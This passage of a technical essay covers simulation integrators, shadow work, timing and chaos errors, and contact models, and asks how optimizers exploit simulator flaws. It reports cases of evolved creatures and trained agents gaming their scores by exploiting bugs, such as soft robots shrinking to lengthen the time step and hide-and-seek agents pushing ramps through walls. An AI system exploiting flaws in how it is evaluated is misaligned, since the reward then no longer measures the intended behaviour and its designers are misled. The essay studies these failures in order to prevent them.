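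The rule that decides when to switch also has to be symmetric. *Switching integrators reversibly in the astrophysical N-body problem* (Hernandez and Dehnen, 2023) tested this on a mass held by springs, which moves in an ellipse. The program used the exact solution near the centre and Verlet, with 100 steps per orbit, farther out. Both methods are well behaved on their own. When the program chose the method using only the position at the start of each step, the energy error grew steadily to 4.9% after 1,000 orbits. When it also checked the position at the end of the step, and repeated the step if the two positions called for different methods, the error stayed between −0.024% and +0.066% with no clear drift. The program had to repeat only about 2% of the steps.

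This is the most similar published example to the stiffness machine. In both cases, each stretch of motion conserves its own slightly altered energy, and the false energy enters when the program switches from one stretch to the next. Variable time steps caused problems for early symplectic methods for the same reason.

### Shadow work

Molecular simulators have a name for energy of this kind. Sivak, Chodera and Crooks (2013), in *Using Nonequilibrium Fluctuation Theorems to Understand and Correct Errors*, study Langevin dynamics, in which friction and random kicks stand in for the surrounding liquid. They divide the energy change in each step into three parts:

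ΔE = Q + W_prot + W_shad

Q is the heat exchanged with the surroundings, W_prot is the protocol work, and W_shad is the shadow work, which the integrator does because its steps are finite. They picture the integrator as a hidden experimenter. At the start of each step, it changes the true Hamiltonian into the modified one (they call this the shadow Hamiltonian), then moves the system while conserving the modified energy, and finally changes the Hamiltonian back. These two changes do work on the system, as a motor would.

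For the stiffness machine under symplectic Euler, with switches exactly at ±a, the heat is zero, the protocol work is zero over a half-cycle and the shadow work is 3hav. The program can measure the shadow work without the modified Hamiltonian by subtracting the heat and the protocol work from the change in true energy over the step.

In an undriven, frictionless system, the shadow work mostly alternates between adding and removing energy. The random kicks of Langevin dynamics prevent this. Sivak and colleagues explain that the integrator tends to add energy as shadow work while the simulated surroundings remove it as heat, so energy flows steadily through a box of liquid that should be in equilibrium with its surroundings.

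They measured how far this pushes simulated water from equilibrium. For 220 flexible water molecules and a typical step of 1 femtosecond, the free energy was 11.4 ± 0.2 kT too high, or about 0.05 kT per molecule, where kT is the thermal energy scale at the simulated temperature. This excess is the most work anyone could extract as the water relaxed to equilibrium. The total shadow work is a separate quantity that keeps accumulating. The deviation grew as the fourth power of the step, so halving the step should reduce it to about 0.7 kT. Making the molecules rigid removes the fastest vibrations, and the step then had to be about 5 femtoseconds to produce a similar deviation.

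Their second experiment is closer to the case of a robot, because something deliberately drives the system. They dragged a particle with a moving energy well and used the work to estimate a free energy change whose true value was zero. Using the protocol work alone gave an error that grew roughly as h², which disappeared once they added the shadow work. They ran the test 100 million times, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

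This only works if the program keeps heat, protocol work and shadow work apart. The companion paper *Time Step Rescaling Recovers Continuous-Time Dynamical Properties for Discrete-Time Langevin Integration* (2013) states that the integrator must handle each in a separate substep and be symmetric in time. Its method changes the Hamiltonian in the middle of the step, with half of the motion before the change and half after, which avoids the one-sided timing that the stiffness machine exploits.

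Shadow work would be a useful warning sign in a robot simulator. If it keeps growing in one direction, the robot is gaining energy from the integrator's errors. The designer could also count it as part of the motor's energy use, so that the optimizer no longer benefits from it, although the motion would still be wrong. Both uses require correct energy accounting for friction and contact, because any mistake there would also look like shadow work. Molecular simulators can also reject steps at random according to their shadow work, but each rejected step has to reverse the velocities. That is acceptable for sampling the states of a liquid, but it makes the method useless for simulating a walking robot.

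### Making the books balance

A better repair is to use an integrator with no shadow work, so that the motor's work accounts for the energy exactly. The discrete-gradient rule already does this for an undriven particle. We can add a motor force u and a drag γ:

q′ = q + h(p + p′)/2  
p′ = p − h(U(q′) − U(q))/(q′ − q) + hu − hγ(p + p′)/2

Multiplying the second equation by the average momentum (p + p′)/2 gives

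H′ − H = u(q′ − q) − hγ((p + p′)/2)²

The first term on the right is the motor's force times the distance the mass moved, and the second is the energy lost to drag, which can never be negative. These two terms account for the whole energy change, so the integrator adds no energy of its own. A motor can change the stiffness between steps, with its work calculated at the mass's current position. Each step then conserves the energy for the current stiffness, so neither the stiffness machine nor any other cycle of stiffness changes produces free energy, apart from solver and rounding error.

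Kinon, Morandin and Schulze (2025) prove such a balance for a much wider class of machines, including ones with rigid links, in *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations*. Port-Hamiltonian models describe a system by its energy and by the "ports" through which energy enters and leaves, such as a motor shaft. In every step, the energy changes by exactly the work that came in through the ports minus the losses, so it can't rise by more than the motors supplied. This is the kind of work bound a safety proof needs.

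Their numerical test had four masses joined by two rigid bars and two nonlinear springs, with friction. With a step of 0.01, the energy lost in each step matched the friction losses to within numerical error, but with the implicit midpoint rule it did not. At a step of 0.25, their method still gave physically sensible results, while the midpoint rule sometimes added energy to a system that could only lose it. Neither method could solve its equations at steps of 0.4 or more. The test had no motor, so only the proof covers the motor's work, which is the part of the energy balance that matters most for an optimizer. The proof is short, though, and uses the same multiplication as the one above.

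An exact energy balance doesn't make the motor realistic. If the model lets a motor recover all the energy from a braking joint, or deliver unlimited power, the optimizer can exploit that without violating the balance. If the score ignores energy use, the balance also doesn't stop the robot from drawing as much energy as the motor can supply.

### Forced variational integrators

Variational integrators can also handle motors. The usual method adds the work that a force would do in a small displacement to the discretized action principle. With a motor force u on the spring, the simplest version is

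qₙ₊₁ − 2qₙ + qₙ₋₁ = h²(uₙ − ω²qₙ)

where uₙ is the average of the forces in the steps before and after. This gives a good account of how the force changes the momentum, but it does not make the energy balance exact.

*Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* tries to get both by letting the time step vary. At each step the program solves two equations together, one for the next position and one for the time when the system reaches it. The second equation accounts for the energy, including the work done by outside forces. For an unforced particle in a double well, with a first time step of 0.01, the error in the conserved energy was about 10⁻¹⁴. A fixed-step variational integrator had errors of about 10⁻⁸ from one starting point and 10⁻⁶ from another.

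The method conserves a discrete energy, which it calculates from pairs of neighbouring positions and which differs from the particle's real energy by far more than 10⁻¹⁴. With a first step of 0.1, the discrete energy was conserved even better, but the path became slightly less accurate near a turning point. A larger step makes the equations easier to solve accurately, so the reported energy error can shrink while the motion becomes less accurate.

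The fixed-step version did better in the forced test, a spring with drag. Both methods followed the exact motion closely and started with equal energy errors, but the fixed-step method's error shrank faster. The paper gives two reasons. First, once a force acts, the quantity that the adaptive method tracks includes the force's work during the step, so it no longer corresponds to the real energy. Second, the time step kept growing as the spring lost energy, which made the velocity estimates worse and would eventually make the method unstable. When the researchers reversed the sign of the drag so that it added energy, the step kept shrinking instead. A motor that steadily adds energy to a robot might therefore make such a simulation extremely slow.

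Three years later, *Performance Assessment of Energy-preserving, Adaptive Time-step Variational Integrators* (Sharma, Borggaard and colleagues, 2021) still called the usefulness of these methods an open question. On a planet's orbit, the paper's method had an energy error of about 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 10⁻⁷ for variational integrators that adapt the time step for efficiency. But its equations are sensitive to small numerical errors and have no solution at some states. An optimizer that searches millions of motions would probably encounter such states.

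## A tuned oscillator and a double pendulum: right energy, wrong motion

An integrator can conserve energy and still compute the wrong motion. On the frictionless spring, the energy determines how far the mass swings and how fast it passes the centre, but not when it gets there. In a double pendulum, the energy doesn't even determine the path. Errors in timing or path don't create free energy, but either can lead an optimizer to a plan that works only in the simulator.

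### The simulated spring runs fast

On the spring, Störmer–Verlet computes positions that satisfy

qₙ₊₁ − 2qₙ + qₙ₋₁ = −h²ω²qₙ

To find the frequency of the computed motion, we can try qₙ = A cos(nω′h), a steady swing at some unknown frequency ω′. Substituting this into the rule gives 2cos(ω′h) − 2 = −h²ω², which simplifies to

sin(ω′h/2) = ωh/2

For small steps, ω′ is therefore about ω(1 + ω²h²/24), which is slightly too high. This is a phase error, an error in the motion's timing.

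At ωh = 0.2, or about 31 steps per period, the simulated frequency is 0.17% too high. The energy never varies by more than about 1%, however long the run, but the timing error adds up. After 300 periods the simulated mass is half a period ahead, so it is at the far left when the real mass is at the far right. Halving the step cuts the error to a quarter but doesn't stop it from growing. Symplectic Euler computes the same positions, so it has the same timing error.

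Conserving the energy exactly makes the timing worse. On a spring, the discrete-gradient rule is identical to implicit midpoint, whose numerical frequency ω′ satisfies tan(ω′h/2) = ωh/2. This frequency is too low by a fraction of about ω²h²/12, twice the size of Verlet's error. With the same step, the simulated spring falls half a period behind after about 150 periods, even though its energy has no error.

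### A push at the wrong frequency

Suppose the real oscillator has a little friction and a quality factor Q of 1,000, which means that it loses about 0.6% of its energy per period. A small push in time with the swing can build up a large motion, but the timing has to be very accurate. If the frequency of the push is wrong by a small fraction δ, the final amplitude falls to about

1/√(1 + 4Q²δ²)

of its maximum. With Q = 1,000, an error of 0.05% already costs 29% of the amplitude.

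An optimizer searching for the most effective push in the Verlet simulator will choose the simulated resonant frequency, which is 0.17% too high. The simulator predicts the full resonant amplitude almost exactly, but on the real oscillator this push reaches only about 29% of it. The push starts in step with the swing and gradually drifts out of step, until it slows the mass instead of driving it. The optimizer has probably also tried the correct frequency and rejected it, because in the simulator that frequency gives only about 29% of the maximum amplitude.

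A catch or a rendezvous depends on timing in the same way. If a ball on a spring swings once per second and the simulator takes 100 steps per second, the ball simulated with Verlet is 10 milliseconds early after a minute. A search that tunes when a robot's hand closes will match the simulated ball, and a hand with less than 10 milliseconds to spare will miss the real one. Every plan the optimizer tries contains this timing error, so it doesn't need to find a rare fault. The more precisely it tunes the timing, the more the plan depends on the error.

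In practice, uncertainty about the physical parameters is often a bigger problem than the integrator. An engineer who knows a spring's stiffness to within 1% knows its frequency only to within 0.5%, which is three times Verlet's error in this example. A push at a fixed frequency would then probably fail even with a perfect integrator. The integrator's error matters more when the model is very well calibrated. An engineer can also hide that error by adjusting the simulated stiffness until the simulated frequency matches a measured one, but the error returns if the time step later changes.

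### Timing against energy

RK4 tracks the oscillator's phase more accurately than Verlet but conserves energy less well. At ωh = 0.2, it loses about 0.8% of the spring's energy over 300 periods. Its frequency is too low by a fraction of about (ωh)⁴/120, so it ends up 0.004 of a period late, while Verlet's timing is off by half a period. RK4 computes the force four times per step and Verlet only once, so the table compares them with equal numbers of force evaluations.

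| Method | ωh | Force evaluations per period | Timing error after 300 periods | Energy error after 300 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verlet | 0.2 | 31 | 0.50 period early | within 1% |
| RK4 | 0.8 | 31 | 0.80 period late | 99.96% lost |
| Verlet | 0.05 | 126 | 0.031 period early | within 0.06% |
| RK4 | 0.2 | 126 | 0.004 period late | 0.8% lost |

With few force evaluations per period, Verlet is more accurate in both energy and timing. RK4's timing becomes more accurate than Verlet's at about 42 evaluations per period, and at 126 its timing error is about one-eighth of Verlet's. RK4 would then be the better choice for planning a catch after 300 periods. Over 30,000 periods, RK4 would lose 57% of the energy, while Verlet's energy would still be within 0.06% of the correct value. By then Verlet would be three periods ahead and RK4 0.4 of a period behind, so neither would be accurate enough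 to plan a catch, but Verlet would still give the right amplitude. The better integrator therefore depends on how long the simulation runs and what the optimizer's score measures.

A method can get both the energy and the motion right. Rojas-Quintero and colleagues simulated a spinning top whose axis nods up and down as it turns, a motion with a known exact solution. The table shows the largest relative errors with 20 steps per nod.

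| Nods | Midpoint: energy | Midpoint: tilt | RK4: energy | RK4: tilt | Simpson: energy | Simpson: tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0028 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00027 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.093 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 21 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 21 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 21 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 21 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.18 |

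Implicit midpoint's energy error stays at one part in 100,000 throughout, but its tilt is badly wrong after ten nods. The tilt error presumably stops growing at 21 because the simulated top is then leaning as far as it can while the real one is almost upright. The Simpson method keeps both errors small, although its tilt error still grows in proportion to time.

Integrators can perform well over long runs without being symplectic. *Fast and Furious* (2026) presents Lobbie, a high-order integrator for planetary orbits, and reports that its speed and energy conservation are comparable to those of symplectic methods. However, one of three integrators tested in *Symplectic Integrators in Corotating Coordinates* (2022) nearly conserved energy over long runs but failed to reproduce the motion.

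For planets, the timing error can also depend on where in the orbit the simulation starts. *Significant improvement in planetary system simulations from statistical averaging* (2021) explains that the starting point changes the value of the modified Hamiltonian, which the integrator then conserves. This biases the size of the computed orbit, and therefore its period. The paper reduces the error by averaging over several runs. An optimizer that can choose the starting point might pick the one whose timing error helps its score.

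### How a rounding error takes over a double pendulum

Phase error on a spring grows in proportion to time, and a smaller step can keep it under control for as long as a task lasts. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially. If two double pendulums start a tiny distance d₀ apart, the distance between their states grows on average like

d(t) ≈ d₀e^(λt)

until the two motions have nothing in common. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate of this growth over a long time, and a bounded system is chaotic if λ is positive. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which the distance grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

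Computers normally store numbers to about 16 digits, so each operation can introduce a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Since the natural logarithm of 10¹⁶ is about 37, this error grows to the size of the motion after about 37 Lyapunov times. If the Lyapunov time of a double pendulum is half a second, the simulation cannot predict the motion beyond about 18 seconds. The time-step error is usually much larger than the rounding error, so the prediction fails sooner. With Verlet, a step ten times smaller reduces the time-step error about a hundredfold, but this delays the failure by fewer than five Lyapunov times.

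*A Conjecture about Molecular Dynamics* shows how short these times can be. Tupper simulated 100 particles with Verlet and tracked the position of one. With a time step of 0.01, the simulation conserved energy well for at least 100 time units, but the particle's path separated completely from a much more accurate calculation after about 1.2 time units. With a step ten times smaller, the paths took about 2.5 time units to separate.

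The energy can stay nearly constant during all this because it is only one number, while a double pendulum's state has four (two angles and two momenta). Conserving the energy confines the state to a three-dimensional surface, and errors can grow along that surface without changing the energy. Larger systems leave more room for error. *Computational Methods for Collisional Stellar Systems* (2023), a review of star-cluster simulations, notes that checking energy, angular momentum and the centre of mass shows only that the system is still in an allowed region. For 100 stars, the state has 600 numbers, and these checks constrain about ten combinations of them.

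Portegies Zwart (2026), in *Validating direct solvers for Newton's gravitational N-body problem*, measured the energy error and the error in positions and velocities for a cluster of 100 stars. To get a reference solution, he increased the number of digits and the accuracy of the integrator until the solution's leading digits stopped changing. This took about two weeks on eight processor cores. Ordinary 16-digit arithmetic lost roughly three digits per time unit, and after six time units the positions and velocities had on average 2.5 correct digits. In a run with a finer step, the energy error was two parts in ten billion.

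Taking ever smaller steps doesn't solve the problem either. In his simulations of three stars that pass close to each other, reducing the step below a certain size made the energy error grow again, because the extra steps added more rounding error.

### Selection for luck

Suppose an optimizer has to choose how to release a double pendulum so that its lower end hits a small target a minute later. Each release has a 1% chance of success, both in the simulator and in reality. After a minute, the simulated and real motions have decorrelated, so a release that succeeds in the simulator still has only a 1% chance of succeeding in reality.

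If the optimizer simulates 1,000 releases, about ten will hit the target, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. The optimizer reports one of the hits as its solution. On the real pendulum, that release still has a 1% chance of working. Rerunning the simulation usually gives the same hit because the program repeats the same rounding errors, so the plan looks more reliable than it is.

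A longer search and a harder task widen the gap between simulation and reality. If the pendulum has to hit three targets in a row, each with an independent 1% chance, a million simulated releases will probably include one that hits all three. That same release has only a one-in-a-million chance of hitting all three in reality.

A better integrator wouldn't help here. If an engineer can set the release angle only to within a thousandth of a radian, that error grows to dominate the real pendulum's motion after about seven Lyapunov times, or 3.5 seconds. Even with a perfect simulator, the engineer couldn't predict which release will hit the target a minute later.

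Evolved creatures can get scores of this kind. In *Dealing with rounding error problems in evolutionary physical simulation*, Pilat, Suzuki and Arita (2012) simulated a simple virtual creature from different starting positions and scored it by distance. Rounding errors made the score depend on the starting position, and the differences could be large over a long test.

A simulated creature can walk a different distance depending on where it starts, even on a uniform floor. Floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions, are more closely spaced near zero, so the same motion rounds differently in different places. Portegies Zwart found a similar effect with three stars on a stable orbit. His simulation lost about seven more digits in 16-digit arithmetic when he made the whole system move through space at high speed, though this shouldn't affect the stars' motion relative to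 each other.

If evolution tests every creature only once, from the same spot, it can therefore favour one whose rounding errors happened to carry it a little farther. Unlike Sims's twitching swimmers, such a creature may have no ability that its descendants could improve.

### What astronomers found when they checked

Astronomers have studied for decades whether chaotic simulations can be trusted. The N-body problem, the motion of several bodies under each other's gravity, is generally chaotic for three or more bodies, and astronomers cannot rerun a real galaxy to check their simulations. They mostly accept that individual runs are wrong but hope that the statistics of many runs are accurate. *Chaos in self-gravitating many-body systems* (2021) says that this statistical validity remains "an article of faith".

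Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2014), in *On the Reliability of N-body Simulations*, tested it on groups of three stars that interact until one escapes. They computed each case with an ordinary program and with one that could use as many digits as necessary. At least half of the ordinary runs ended up on a completely different path from the more precise ones. But the errors of those runs were symmetric around zero, so the statistics were correct as long as the step was small enough and they excluded runs with an energy error above 10%. In the runs that stayed close to the true path, a bias in the integrator's energy biased the results.

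Hernandez, Hadden and Makino (2019) asked in *Are long-term N-body simulations reliable?* whether symplectic integrators give better statistics. They simulated a small body orbiting a star, disturbed by a planet, for about 200 Lyapunov times. Each experiment used 1,001 starting positions spaced 10⁻¹⁴ apart, and they compared the distributions of orbit sizes once the runs retained no trace of where they had started. They found that symplectic methods were not clearly more accurate than a Runge–Kutta method. However, the simplest symplectic method was about seven times faster at a suitable time step, which left time for more runs, and more runs improved the statistics.

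In one test, the method with the smaller error in the Jacobi constant, which plays the role of energy in this problem, produced less accurate statistics. A refined symplectic method had a median error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the simple version. With ten times as many runs, the simple version's mismatch with the reference distribution halved, while the refined version's didn't shrink. The refinement slightly shifts the starting state, so it may have computed accurate statistics for a slightly different orbit.

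Every symplectic method gave distorted distributions once the time step was so large that the energy error got out of control. Checking the energy can therefore identify a bad simulation, but beyond a certain point, better energy conservation doesn't make a chaotic simulation more reliable.

Mercury's orbit has been a test of how small the time step needs to be. In some simulations, the pull of the other planets stretches the orbit until it nearly meets Venus. Hernandez, Zeebe and Hadden (2021) argued in *Stepsize errors in the N-body problem* that all the Solar System simulations they examined contained some artificial chaos. A fixed time step can resonate with the planets' orbital frequencies, and the resulting chaos can change the computed probability that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable, even with a symplectic integrator.

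In *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022), Abbot, Hernandez, Hadden and colleagues ran 5,500 new simulations of the next five billion years, varying Mercury's starting position by centimetres. Their results agreed with two older sets that used different integrators and more detailed physics. Mercury's orbit became unstable in about 1% of the 9,601 new and older simulations combined. Another earlier set, with a step of about eight days, gave a significantly higher rate for part of that time, which fits the claim that its step was too large. The statistics can therefore be quite robust, though the step size still matters.

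The same simulations also show selection for luck. An optimizer searching for a shift of a few centimetres that destabilizes Mercury would find one that works in simulation after about a hundred tries. If someone could make the same shift to the real planet, its orbit would still have about a 1% chance of becoming unstable.

### Shadowing and its limits

Shadowing is the usual theoretical defence of chaotic simulations. It involves finding an exact motion of the original system that starts from a slightly different state and stays close to the computed motion, whereas backward error analysis alters the system itself. If such a shadow exists, the simulation shows something that the real system could do.

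Mathematicians have proved that shadows exist for uniformly hyperbolic systems, in which the directions of stretching and shrinking stay clearly separate everywhere. *Shadowing high-dimensional Hamiltonian systems* points out that Hamiltonian systems generally aren't uniformly hyperbolic, so there is no reason to expect shadows to be easy to find. It also raises the question of whether the shadows are typical of the system's motion.

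A simulation's shadow, the exact trajectory that stays close to it, may not be typical of the system. Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, study variations of the tent map, a simple chaotic rule that doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces a number between 1 and 2 with 4 − 2x. Repeating the rule from almost any start gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2. But some special starts, whose binary digits tend to repeat, keep giving numbers below 1 more than half of the time. Such a sequence obeys the rule exactly and looks chaotic, yet nobody would find it by choosing a start at random. They prove that the shadows of a slightly altered map can almost surely be atypical in this way, so a simulation can have a shadow and still give the wrong statistics.

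The evidence for correct statistics is mostly experimental. In Tupper's simulations, the distribution of the distance a particle had moved was practically the same for every step size h he tried, long after the individual paths had separated. He conjectured that the error in the mean squared distance is at most proportional to h² for an exponentially long time, and explained why neither backward error analysis nor shadowing could prove it.

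Even a complete proof wouldn't help with a single chosen plan. The exact trajectory that shadows a successful simulated double-pendulum release starts from a slightly different state, which the engineer would have to find and reproduce to many digits. Correct statistics describe the average over many random starts, but the optimizer chose its plan because of one unusual result. With correct statistics, the engineer can learn from the simulator that releases hit the target 1% of the time, but the chosen release would also hit it only 1% of the time.

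An optimizer can also find starting states that random sampling would miss. For example, a pendulum on a one-metre rod of negligible weight can in theory balance upside down with no control. If the program measures the angle from the hanging position, it can place the pendulum no closer than about 10⁻¹⁶ radians from upright, and the simulated pendulum then takes about 12 seconds to fall. A real one released a thousandth of a radian from upright falls in about 2.4 seconds. In a ten-second test, an optimizer could get a perfect score for balancing by doing nothing, with the energy correct throughout.

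### Feedback and randomized simulation

Feedback is the most direct remedy for both kinds of error. A controller that measures the real oscillator and pushes each time the mass passes the centre will drive it at its resonant frequency, whatever frequency the simulator predicted. In an unstable system, errors grow at the rate λ, but they shrink if the controller reduces them faster than that. The simulation then has to be accurate only over the controller's reaction time.

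Feedback can correct errors only if the sensors and motors are fast enough and the motors are strong enough. During a delay T, an error grows by a factor of about e^(λT), and it may become too large for the motors to correct. Feedback also can't help when the robot can't act on the system, as with a ball in the air or a double pendulum after its release. If the simulated controller receives the exact state while the real one has noisy sensors, the optimizer may produce a controller that relies on information the real robot doesn't have.

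The other common remedy is to test each plan many times with small random changes to the starting state, masses, friction or sensor readings, and have the optimizer use the average score. Suppose 990 of 1,000 plans work 1% of the time and the other ten work half the time. With one test each, about ten poor plans and five good ones succeed, so a plan chosen from the successes has about a 17% chance of working in reality. With 20 tests each, the good plans succeed about ten times and the poor ones almost never succeed more than three times.

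If each of 1,000 plans works 1% of the time and is tested 20 times, the best will typically succeed two or three times, an apparent success rate of 10 to 15%. Retesting that plan with new random changes reveals that this rate is inflated, provided that the optimizer doesn't use the new results to search further. If there is no reliable way to release a double pendulum, randomization can't produce one, though it can show that none of the tested releases is reliable.

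The random changes also have to cover the integrator's frequency error. If only the start of the swing varies, Verlet's frequency is still 0.17% too high in every run, and the average score has the same bias. Varying the stiffness by 1% in either direction changes the frequency by about 0.5%, enough to cover the error. A push at a fixed frequency then scores badly in most runs, which favors controllers that use feedback.

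Roboticists have found that the type of noise matters. Meeden, in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, found that some robot sensors tend to err together, while simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise. Controllers evolved with partly shared noise worked better on real robots. *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2022) reports that varying the robot's body during evolution produced better solutions, even for conditions that didn't vary. It also reports that testing each candidate several times isn't always useful. Testing each one twenty times leaves time for only a twentieth as many candidates, which isn't worthwhile if luck has little effect on the scores.

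## Evolved creatures and hide-and-seek agents: exploits in collision and contact

A robot walks, jumps or grasps by touching things, and its motion changes abruptly at each contact. Simulators usually have separate code that detects when bodies touch and computes the forces between them. Errors in this code can let an optimizer get energy from nothing or move objects in impossible ways, even if the integrator computes all other motion well.

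### Creatures thrown into the air

Karl Sims evolved jumping creatures as well as swimmers. Lehman and colleagues report that the jumpers exploited a bug in the collision code. When a creature touched the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air.

The anecdote doesn't include details of the error, but corners are difficult for collision code in general. The direction that separates two flat faces is clear, but when two corners meet, several directions may be almost equally good, and a tiny movement can change which one the program picks. An impulse in the wrong direction or of the wrong size can then add energy.

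Suppose two surfaces move relative to each other at velocity c just before a collision and c′ just after it, and the collision delivers an impulse λ. For rigid bodies, including jointed ones, the kinetic energy changes by exactly

ΔE = λ · (c + c′)/2

If two parts meet at 1 metre per second and separate at the same speed, their relative velocities before and after the collision average zero and the energy stays the same. If an error makes them separate at 10 metres per second, the average is 4.5 metres per second in the direction of the impulse, so each unit of impulse adds 4.5 units of energy.

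This formula doesn't include the time step. If the collision code computed a wrong impulse, neither a shorter step nor a symplectic integrator would have stopped Sims's jumpers, and the collision code itself had to be fixed. Conserving momentum might not have stopped them either. Even if the impulses on the two parts are equal and opposite, a part that shoots downward can push off from the ground and throw the creature upward.

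### Why the energy theorem doesn't cover contact

The long-time energy theorem covers only smooth, frictionless motion. When rigid bodies collide, their velocities jump in an instant, and friction removes energy.

The friction force also changes abruptly. In Coulomb's law, the standard model of dry friction, the friction on a sliding surface opposes the sliding and equals μ times the normal force (the force pressing the surfaces together). While the surfaces stick, friction can take any value up to that limit, so positions and velocities alone don't determine it, as Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contact Models in Robotics*.

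Simulators also have to correct overlap between bodies, which can add energy that has no physical source. A program that checks positions once per step often detects a collision only after the bodies have moved into each other. One common correction, which Le Lidec and colleagues describe, gives the bodies a separating velocity proportional to the depth of the overlap divided by the time step. Suppose the correction is set to remove a fifth of the overlap per step, and a body is 1 centimetre deep in the floor. With a step of 1 millisecond, the body leaves at 2 metres per second, fast enough to rise 20 centimetres.

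This error is smaller in an ordinary collision. A body arriving at speed v can sink in by at most hv in one step of length h, so the correction alone pushes it back at no more than a fifth of v. Overlaps can be deeper when, for example, a strong motor presses two body parts together. A shorter step then makes the correction push them apart faster, because it is set to remove the same fraction of the overlap in less time.

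### Soft robots that changed their own time step

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these robots were more stable. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells. The time step was then long enough that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program pushed the cells back out with an upward force, which gave the robots free energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

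Penalty contact, a common way to model collisions, works like this. It lets bodies overlap and pushes them apart with a stiff spring. A bouncing ball shows how it can add energy. Take a ball of mass 1 with no gravity or damping, and let the ground push back with a force of ω² times the depth. During contact, symplectic Euler conserves p² + ω²q² − hω²pq, where q is the height above the surface. Suppose the ball arrives at speed v, and its first computed position below the surface is at depth s. It leaves at speed v′, and its first position back above the surface is at height s′. The conserved quantity has the same value at both moments, which gives

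v′² − v² = ω²s′(hv′ − s′) − ω²s(hv − s)

The energy change therefore depends on where the computed positions happen to fall. With hω = 0.5, a ball that reaches the surface exactly at the end of a step leaves with 4.5% more energy than it arrived with. The same bounce run backwards loses about 4%. Each bounce can multiply the energy by at most 1/(1 − h²ω²/4), so doubling a short step roughly quadruples the largest possible gain. Störmer–Verlet computes the same positions and has the same error, even though it is symplectic and symmetric in time.

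Over many random bounces, the energy gains and losses should roughly cancel. But an optimizer can adjust a creature's size, stiffness or timing until it gains energy from its bounces.

An energy-preserving integrator would remove this gain. The contact spring has an energy function, though not a smooth one, and the discrete-gradient rule conserves energy whatever the function's shape, so the ball would always leave at the speed at which it arrived. Such an integrator might therefore have stopped Cheney's robots from gaining free energy, if its equations still had a solution at such long time steps. The robots could still have sunk into the ground and used energy from their own muscle cells to vibrate.

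Cheney's team instead increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the time-step calculation to reduce ground penetration. The added damping also removes energy that a real robot would keep, and the minimum size blocks only the exploit that evolution had already found. The time-step change addresses the cause, but it doesn't set a limit on how much energy a contact can add.

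### Ramps pushed through walls

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and the hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb into shelters, which gave the hiders a reason to get rid of the ramps.

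*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes hiders that put a ramp out of the seekers' reach by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle until it went through the wall. The researchers had added walls around the play area because hiders in an early version ran away forever, holding a piece of wall behind them as a screen.

MuJoCo treats contact as a soft constraint. At each step, it solves an optimization problem to find forces that resist overlap but still allow a little. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that this softness makes the problem easier to solve, but that the amount MuJoCo allows has no physical justification. In *CENIC*, Kurtz and Castro (2025) dropped a model of the four-legged robot Spot in MuJoCo with a step of 1 millisecond, and the robot sank up to 3.1 centimetres into the ground.

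The ramp probably went through the wall in a similar way. A hard push makes the two bodies overlap, and the simulator usually separates them along the shortest path. Once the ramp is deep enough in the wall or corner, the shortest path can lead to the far side, so the contact force pushes the ramp out of the play area.

The hiders' own effort could supply all the energy for this, so conserving energy wouldn't prevent it. A soft wall is like a hill of finite height, so a body with enough energy can cross it even if the program solves the equations perfectly.

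Energy-preserving integrators can also let a fast body pass through a thin wall. If the body is in front of the wall at one step and behind it at the next, the contact energy is zero at both positions. The discrete-gradient rule calculates the force from the difference between those energies, so the force can be zero. The body then passes through the wall at constant speed, with its energy exactly conserved.

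According to the technology site Packt Hub, OpenAI's list of exploits also includes seekers that launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. A correction for overlap could have caused this, but the list doesn't give a cause.

### Sliding bodies and hard contact

Soft contact models can also change how bodies slide. To make the contact problem easier to solve, MuJoCo and another robotics simulator, Drake, relax the rule that a surface stops pushing on a body once the body moves away from it. Le Lidec and colleagues show that the surface can then push on a sliding body from a distance equal to the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 metre per second, that distance is 5 millimetres.

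The normal force does positive work as the body rises to this height. In Le Lidec and colleagues' equations, this work exactly equals the energy that friction removes, if both are calculated with the velocities after the step. The contact doesn't create energy overall, but it can turn sliding motion into upward motion, when friction should only have slowed the sliding.

Hard-constraint contact allows no overlap at the end of a step. The surfaces can push but not pull, and they can push only while they touch. With no bounce and no correction for earlier overlap, we can show that such a contact never adds energy. The impulse changes the contact velocity by Gλ, where the matrix G depends on the masses and shapes of the bodies. Substituting c = c′ − Gλ into the energy formula gives

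ΔE = λ · c′ − (λ · Gλ)/2

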